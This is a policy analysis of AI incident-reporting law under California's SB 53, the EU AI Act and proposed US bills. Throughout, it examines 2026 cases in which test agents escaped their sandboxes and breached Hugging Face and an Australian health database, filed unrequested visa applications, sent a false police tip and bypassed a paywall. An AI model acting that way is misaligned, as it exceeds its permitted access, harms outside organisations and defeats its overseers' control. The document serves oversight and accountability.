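State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model autonomously did something no user had requested. It did not require injury or deception, so the breach would have been much more likely to qualify. But someone would still have had to show an increased risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, which is the main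 obstacle to qualifying under SB 53.

### Answers required before the report

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only after a report and an investigation. Determining whether the agents deceived OpenAI requires reading the transcripts. Determining whether the breach demonstrated greater catastrophic risk requires finding out how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how their safeguards differed from those of public models. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after it discovered its role, and the report left out the exact instructions.

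As a member of the public, Hugging Face could have reported the attack through the state's portal on 16 July, the day of its announcement. It would have been asked on the form why the event qualified as a critical safety incident. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had attacked it, so it couldn't have known whether the model had deceived its developer.

The duty to report falls on the developer, which has the logs, so the developer also decides whether an event qualifies. If it decides that an event doesn't, it files nothing, and the state has no chance to disagree. California could form a view on the Hugging Face breach because the victim and OpenAI had both disclosed it publicly.

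The 15-day deadline has a similar weakness. It runs from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", so a company still working out whether an event meets the definition can argue that the 15 days haven't begun. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which may allow the same argument. SB 1047 addressed this by counting from when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened.

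A report would have added little for the public in the Hugging Face case. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the report would have been due on 4 August. By then the two companies had published more than the form requires, and the state would have kept the report confidential. A wider definition could have been more useful in the case of the Australian health database. OpenAI learned of that breach in August and didn't tell Australia until early September. If unauthorised access to someone else's system had been enough to require a report, California would have known within 15 days and could have passed the report to the federal government, which could have warned Australia.

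### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition also has the advantage of limiting the burden of reporting. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature mentions avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. A four-item form takes almost no effort to fill in, but lawyers and engineers have to decide whether to file it, often while the engineers are busy stopping the incident. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this burden and suggest a simple initial notice when a full report would get in the way, and periodic reports for most events that don't need a rapid response.

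Regulators who receive too many reports can also miss the important ones. If developers had sent California all the tens of thousands of cases under review in late September 2026, the Office of Emergency Services could have been as overwhelmed as the nuclear regulator was before Three Mile Island.

The risk of overloading an agency is a good reason not to make every odd result reportable, but a definition can be broader than SB 53's without going that far. In its July review, Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations and found three, and an agency could easily read three reports. Overload is therefore a weak reason to wait for an injury before requiring a report.

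A harder problem is that a broad duty can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search old records, and a developer that never searches has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a risk assessment can trigger a reporting duty but the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. Among other remedies, they propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for having found a problem. But combined reports can hide problems from the public, as the medical device summaries did with most stapler malfunctions.

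The remaining argument for the definition is that it is clear, but only part of it is. A company can usually tell whether somebody was hurt, but not so easily whether a model was being deceptive or had materially increased catastrophic risk. A rule about unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would cover more events and be easier to apply.

### OpenAI's request

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 24 August 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53, which the company had once opposed, to models in training and testing.

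The request addressed a weakness in SB 53, which doesn't require public transparency reports until a developer releases a model. The law may also miss some models still in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model halfway through training may not have reached that number.

However, extending the law to earlier models would not by itself have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. The duty to report incidents already applies to models that only the developer uses, which is why the form includes a question about internal use. The breach fell outside the law because it did not meet the definition of an incident. Even if the law had covered models in testing, the developer would have had to report the breach only if the model had injured someone, caused a catastrophe or deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

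### The state's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate OpenAI without a report under SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites an early September Politico story that he had opened an inquiry. Bonta already had some leverage over the company through a binding agreement he signed with it when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

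The California Attorney General's office sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Under SB 53, a loss of control is grounds for a report only if it injures someone, so the state might never have learned this number from incident reports. The office alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

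On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, on two grounds:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

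Neither claim depends on whether a model deceived its developer or anyone was injured. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and, Boone reports, to give up any profits from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state also wants money returned to people and organisations that lost it, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. At that rate, 400 violations would reach SB 53's limit of $1 million, and the total could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer.

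California's central allegation is that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI's own technical report gives this some support, since a team had seen the forbidden internet access in May. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to the company's own security alert on 19 July. The difference matters because the state uses the late discovery as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

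OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

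OpenAI published far more than SB 53 would have required, and Anthropic and Meta had breaches too. If the most open company is the first one a state sues, others may decide to publish less. But OpenAI published its reports after the breach, and they don't rebut the allegation that its earlier promises were misleading. Similar failures at other companies are also a poor defence to a claim that the testing was dangerous.

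The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. None of these events, as the complaint describes them, involves an injury or a catastrophe, so SB 53 would require a report only if the agent had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

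PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a bill that would place independent safety auditors in the companies that build the most advanced models. With enough access, such an auditor might have learned of the May warning at OpenAI without waiting for the company to decide whether it was reportable.

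## Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to report *serious incidents*, and its definition covers harms that the laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out. An AI system that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity can cause a serious incident in the EU, but not a critical safety incident in those states. However, the EU's reporting rules for hiring systems will have no practical effect before December 2027. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the tests that led to the July 2026 breaches.

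The Act has two sets of rules for reporting serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and welfare, and most reports under it go to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and reports under it go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice does.

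| Result of the incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, broadly one that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
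| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
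- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses, such as a false diagnosis that a doctor catches before treatment, don't count.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. For example, an infringement of fundamental rights doesn't have to be "serious", so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection would count as a serious incident. A compliance guide from Standard Intelligence gives the example of a recruitment system that discriminates against a significant number of applicants, which suggests a higher threshold than the Act's wording does.

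Serious incidents include harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", which matters because many high-risk systems only advise people. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's interpretation, a wrong medical analysis is reportable even if it harms the patient only after a doctor acts on it. So is a flawed credit assessment that leads a bank to refuse a loan. Without this rule, a provider could avoid most reports by pointing to the human who made the final decision.

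This interpretation is still provisional. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version since.

### A hiring system that discriminates

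Suppose a German company starts selling a tool for screening CVs in January 2028, after the rules take effect, and a Dutch retailer uses it. In March, an analyst at the retailer finds that the tool rejected 90% of applicants from one ethnic group, compared with 70% of equally qualified applicants from other groups. The German company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

| Date | What happens | What the Act requires |
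| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The retailer finds the pattern | The retailer immediately tells the provider, then any importer or distributor and the Dutch market surveillance authority |
| 3 March | The provider reads the message and starts checking the tool | The provider reports as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| 8 March | The provider finds that the tool probably caused the rejections | The provider reports to the Dutch authority immediately |
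| 16 March | Fifteen days have passed since the retailer's discovery | Latest date for the report, if the deadline runs from that discovery |
| Within 7 days of the report | The Dutch authority reviews the case | The authority takes appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban on sales |

The report goes to the Dutch authority because the incident happened in the Netherlands. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts the 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The reference to the deployer may apply only when the deployer has to file the report itself because it can't reach the provider. If so, the German company would have until 18 March, but a cautious company would work to the earlier date.

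The deadline could also be as short as two days. If the provider learned that its tool was discriminating in the same way in at least three member states, the case would probably be a widespread infringement, which it would have to report within that time. A provider that checks its other customers' results could therefore face a shorter deadline than one that doesn't.

It is also unclear when the retailer becomes "aware" of an incident, because it may need a lawyer to determine whether a gap in rejection rates is a legal infringement. California's definition causes a similar problem. The EU rules reduce it by requiring only a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident and by allowing an incomplete first report. They help less when an employer never checks for bias, which the Act doesn't require it to do.

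After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement protects evidence that investigators of medical AI can lose when a developer updates a model. It shouldn't delay an urgent repair much, because the provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission.

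The Dutch authority must notify the Commission immediately. Because the case concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or tell the rejected applicants, who may have the strongest interest in knowing. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

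### When another law already requires a report

The Act tries to avoid making companies report the same event twice. If a provider of an AI system for a sensitive use listed in Annex III already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only fundamental rights infringements. Latham & Watkins give the example of critical infrastructure companies covered by the NIS 2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. If a diagnostic tool contributed to a death, the incident would be reported under the medical device rules, but if it gave worse results for one ethnic group, Article 73 could require a report.

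This division spares companies some paperwork, but an authority that wants to know how often a type of AI system fails may have to combine reports from several regulators. Other duties can still apply to the same event. Since 11 September 2026, for instance, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

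Some reports on high-risk systems will go to the AI Office. If the German company had built its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the German authority. The retailer would still inform the Dutch authority.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Section 3 includes Article 26, which requires deployers to report incidents to providers, and Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 covers only Annex III uses, so it will apply from 2 December 2027.

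Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Article 6 rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

The amended Article 111 supports the same conclusion. When a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This covers every high-risk system now on sale. The amendment therefore postponed Article 73 in practice, and no provider should have to report under it before 2 December 2027.

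Article 111 also creates a longer gap. If the German company had started selling its tool in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design, it would not have to report the discrimination. It could also keep selling the same model to new customers. Frequent updates will probably bring many AI products under the Act, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a city could not keep an old welfare model outside the rules indefinitely.

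### Reports on general-purpose models

The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report the relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

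Providers that follow the Code of Practice report in stages, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

1. An initial report, within the deadlines in the table above, gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. It also describes the provider's response and recommends what the authorities should do.
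2. An updated report follows every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident.
3. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns that the provider found in its monitoring, including data on near misses.

If a provider doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. It may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one, and it must keep the records for at least five years. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

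These reports would contain far more than California's four-item form. Developers would also have to update them regularly, which the US crash reporting order no longer requires. But like the Model Reports, they go to officials, so other developers would depend on the AI Office to warn them.

OpenAI, which signed the Code, linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026. If the breach was a serious incident, an initial report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. If California's law had covered the breach, a report under that law would have been due by 4 August.

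Whether it was a serious incident is less clear. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, so an attack probably has to cause one of the four results it lists. The AI Office could argue that the agents' access to internal datasets and credentials seriously harmed property or infringed data protection rights, but it would need to know what the datasets contained and what the breach cost.

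OpenAI filed a serious incident report, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The filing does not establish that the law required one, since a company can file as a precaution, particularly when the report contains no admissions.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The main doubt comes from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before their provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption lets developers experiment without following rules written for finished products.

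In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, while he reads the duty in Article 55 as applying only to providers of models on the market. A recital to the Act supports this reading, since it describes providers' obligations as starting when they place a model on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

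But his argument concerns only the unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, before the intrusion. If people in the EU could use Sol in that preview, it was already on the market, so the exemption no longer covered tests of it. OpenAI could reply that the test version, with its reduced safeguards, was never on the market, or that the unreleased model caused the damage. The AI Office would need the logs to judge the second claim.

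Another argument comes from the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to report serious incidents and does not limit this to incidents involving a released model. OpenAI was already a provider because it had other models on the market. According to act legal, the Code's reporting commitments cover a model's entire lifecycle. OpenAI agreed to these commitments, but a voluntary code cannot override an exemption in the Act.

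Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. Including development would mean little if Article 2(8) exempted all development activity. Supporters of the exemption can answer that providers must consider development risks once they release a model, but don't have to follow the Act while they are still testing it.

A weaker argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which removes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The agents did attack a real company, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a closed environment, so their accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

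*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act can apply to researchers outside the EU and that its exceptions do not protect all research.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Sol's involvement would explain the difference. For a breach by an unreleased model alone, Küsters's reading seems stronger, because the exemption explicitly names testing, while the arguments against that reading rely on inference. The result would be odd, since a breach does the victim the same damage whether or not the model has been released.

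### The Commission's inquiries

On 31 July 2026, senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. Soares (2026) points out that the providers' obligations had already applied for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic could still object to fines for events in July or earlier, before the Commission had this power. A failure that continued after 2 August would be easier to penalise.

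In early September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the developers. In October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

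*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) made the connection with the breaches public on 14 October. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts the Euronews story, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. This is a useful test of voluntary disclosure, because the AI Office has the power to demand information and found that it needed more even after OpenAI's technical report.

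Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

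Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. It could then fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales without proving that either missed a reporting deadline, and without deciding whether the Act requires a developer to report a breach by an unreleased model.

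## Proposals for a fuller AI incident regime

Most countries have nothing like the EU's reporting duty. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI at the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment was based on public information about countries' arrangements, so a country could do well without ever having received a report.

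Official records of AI incidents are scarce even where reporting is required. US regulators publish reports on medical devices and automated vehicles, but reports on frontier models in California and the EU stay with officials. Sharing incident information between countries is another weak point in the assessment. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share this information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

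*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government began to set up its own voluntary disclosure channel in October 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing on a practice copy of a visa form had found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

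### Report near misses and surprises

California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to report an incident only if it caused harm. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on the information most likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks, such as unexpected capabilities in areas like biology and hacking, and failures of safeguards. Developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The law could require a short form for all these events and detailed reports for a narrower set.

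Three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October that follow a similar idea. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Developers can also report a "control near-miss", an event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May would probably have qualified as a control incident.

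Two bills in the House of Representatives would make reporting compulsory:

- **The AI Incident Reporting Act.** PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes this June bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran. Developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders within 48 hours.
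- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Jay Obernolte's July bill would set a deadline of 72 hours, where an earlier draft allowed 15 days. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

A wider duty also needs a form that people can fill in before they know the cause. Sidhu and colleagues propose one:

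| Part of the form | What the reporter gives |
| --- | --- |
| Report | Whether it is an initial, follow-up or final report, and a number that links them |
| Reporter | Name, organisation, role and contact details |
| Timeline | When the incident began, when somebody detected it and when it ended, each marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| Description | What the system did or failed to do, without explaining why |
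| Systems | Model name and version, intended and actual use, autonomy, connected tools, known safeguards |
| Impact | Who or what was affected and how, the type of harm, the number of people, the cost |
| Causes | Suspected factors in the data, model, deployment, users' behaviour or organisation |

The form requires the model version, which avoids a gap found in the FDA's device reports. Separate dates for when a failure started and when it was detected would show how long it went unnoticed. But the form doesn't suit near misses yet. It requires a type of harm without offering "none" as an option, and it has no field for which safeguard stopped the event. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether near misses should count as incidents at all.

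### Twenty thousand reports

Requiring developers to report every surprise could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. If a developer ran a million agent tests in three months and the agent overstepped its instructions in 2% of them, the developer would have to file 20,000 reports. At half an hour each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about 20 officials working full time for those three months on a single developer.

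The agency could ask for less detail about less serious events. In this illustration, a full report takes 40 hours to study, and a short notice or a sampled case takes half an hour.

| What the agent did | Events | What the agency receives | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entered or affected somebody else's system | 5 | A full report on each | 200 hours |
| Got past a control but stayed within the developer's systems | 200 | A short notice of each | 100 hours |
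| Tried to get past a control and failed | 19,795 | Quarterly totals and a random sample of 300 cases | 150 hours |
| **Total** | **20,000** | | **450 hours** |

One official could now do the work of 20, so the volume of near misses is a better reason to decide in advance how to sort them than to avoid collecting them. Ziosi and her co-authors advise California to make how it sorts incident information one of its first design choices in carrying out SB 53, because those choices will shape how the state manages risks for years. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined the state office that receives the reports.

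Sorting has its own risks. If the May warning at OpenAI had stayed within the company's systems, it would have been one of the 200 short notices, and an official could have overlooked it as easily as OpenAI did. Totals can hide a pattern, as the summaries of stapler malfunctions did. But if a developer also stated how many tests it ran, the agency could calculate an incident rate, which no public archive has.

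The random sample is a check on whether the developer sorted honestly:

*chance of catching a misclassified case = 1 − (1 − share misclassified)^(number sampled)*

If 1% of the cases in the bottom row don't belong there, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only five cases are misplaced, the chance is about 7%. Sampling can therefore expose a developer that habitually plays down its incidents, but it will usually miss a single serious incident that was misplaced.

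Sidhu and colleagues' rule for alerts inside companies could help with rare cases. Under this rule, filters may reduce the number of alerts but must never hide severe ones or suppress a new type of anomaly. An agency could likewise ask for a full report on the first event of any new kind, even if it was harmless.

### Protect the people who report

A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or a prosecutor would want the same facts. OpenAI's own technical report, for instance, supports part of California's lawsuit.

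GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends trying *safe harbours*, which limit the legal consequences for a company that reports early and candidly. The AI Incident Reporting Act would offer some such protection. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the bill would keep reports from the public, and a company would not waive its legal protections by filing one, but the Secretary of Commerce could still use the reports to enforce the law.

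Protecting companies that report incidents could encourage careless testing if filing a report freed them from all responsibility. Neil Chilson, of the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told a House committee on 2 December 2026 that the breaches "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He thinks the law can hold those people to a standard of reasonable care (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

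The protection can cover the report without covering the conduct. A victim would not be able to use the report in court, but could still sue with its own logs and whatever else it could obtain. Aviation's waiver has further limits, including a ten-day deadline and the exclusion of deliberate violations. Applied to the 2026 breaches, similar limits would have separated the cases fairly well:

- Anthropic told the victims it could reach within three days of finding its breaches, so it would probably have qualified.
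- OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach within a day of discovering its role. It would still have had to show that it had not seriously disregarded the warning in May.
- OpenAI learned in August about the breach of Australia's health database and told Australia in early September, so it may well have missed a ten-day deadline.

Aviation's waiver is also meant for individuals, who can lose their livelihood over one mistake. A large AI company usually faces a fine it can afford. The reduced fines that nuclear plant operators can get for correcting their own violations are a better precedent for companies.

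People who report problems need stronger protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. The security company Irregular found breaches involving several developers and told them. If it had told California instead, the developers could have stopped hiring it without violating SB 53. Employees' internal reporting channels are also inconsistent. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed 11 developers' public safety frameworks and found that only four explicitly described a way for staff to escalate concerns, though companies may have channels they don't publish.

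### Create an independent investigator

GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules don't require. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the dates OpenAI chose, whereas a public investigator with a legal right to the evidence could have started with the warning in May.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that were still open after OpenAI's first statement. They show what access an investigator would need.

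| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
| --- | --- |
| How hard was it to escape the test environment? | The network settings and software, and a working copy of the environment |
| Did the instructions or incentives push the model towards the attack? | The exact instructions, the scoring method and full transcripts |
| How did the model differ from the public version? | The model itself, with the same safeguards switched off |
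| Had anyone seen similar behaviour before? | Security records, internal messages and interviews |
| How long did detection take, and why? | Monitoring alerts, and records of who read them |

Developers would have to keep this evidence, so GovAI recommends that the law specify which data they must preserve. Sidhu and colleagues add that any later alteration of the logs should be detectable. If the developer also keeps the model, investigators can rerun the event hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time, which is impossible after a plane crash. They would need to do this in a much more secure environment than the one that failed.

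The body would need security engineers, people who can analyse thousands of transcripts, and specialists in how organisations handle warnings. It should also not test models itself. The UK AI Security Institute has much of the necessary expertise, but one of the 2026 incidents happened in its own tests.

Giving such a body access to unreleased models and unpatched flaws would create another target for spies. Investigators could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and taking only their notes with them. A harder objection to answer is that existing authorities could do the job sooner. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, told the December hearing that he wanted to know where current laws fall short before considering new ones. He also asked how effective a rule would be if it took two or three years to write, since the technology would probably look entirely different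 by then.

Current laws fall short for this purpose. Johnson notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the breaches no human had asked for unauthorised access. Prosecutors and attorneys general also look for someone to blame, which gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible. Burlison's point about speed is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to an investigator, who can still usefully ask who knew about a warning and what they did with it, whatever the next models can do.

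Several proposals before Congress in 2026 would create new bodies or new duties:

| Proposal | Date | What it would create |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June | Compulsory reports to the Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act | July | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Senate bill | July | An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | November | Compulsory safety frameworks, and channels for working with the government and outside researchers |
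| Bipartisan bill | November | A cyber and AI review board |

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed review board that comes closest to an investigator, at least in name. The Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A risk board using that definition could cover dangerous models that fall below California's computing threshold.

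Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would be a regulator who writes rules, receives incident reports and licenses the outside organisations that verify developers' safety, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If a licensed verifier missed the problem behind an incident, the Under Secretary would have to examine a failure in a scheme run by their own office. Aviation keeps its investigators separate from its regulator to avoid this conflict.

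### Let outsiders report too

Dixon and Frase favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. They go further than most legislators on mandatory reporting and would require reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses.

Some incidents have no developer who could report them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. A company that publishes a model for download has no logs of what people do with it, so the first person to notice an attack will probably be a victim. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent reporting that covers open models and agents.

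California's existing public channel is much narrower because it is for catastrophic risk incidents. CalMatters (2025) points out that the law doesn't cover government systems that score people and can lead to fraud accusations, so people like Amsterdam's welfare applicants could not use the channel. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national reporting hub that would use the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, so it could accept both kinds of report.

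Reports from the public will often be wrong. People may not know that an AI system was involved, or which one. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help reporters who lack technical knowledge. AI agents could also fill a public channel with false reports. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing.

These problems matter less if officials treat a public report as a lead to check. Confirmed reports from two channels can also show roughly how much both are missing, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

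*estimated total = developers' reports × public reports ÷ incidents reported by both*

An agency that collects incident reports from both developers and the public can estimate how many incidents neither group reported, which it can't do with developer reports alone. If developers report 60 incidents in a year, the public reports 50, and ten appear in both sets, then 100 distinct incidents have been reported. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300, so about 200 went unreported. This method assumes that the public is equally likely to report an incident whether or not the developer did. In practice, both will report the well-known incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

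### The incentive not to look

All four proposals increase the consequences for a company of finding a problem, so a company may look less. For example, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a developer to report an incident within seven days of learning of it or face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each further day a separate offence. A developer that found a breach and reported it 30 days late could owe about $60 million, while one that never read its logs, and so never learned of the breach, would owe nothing.

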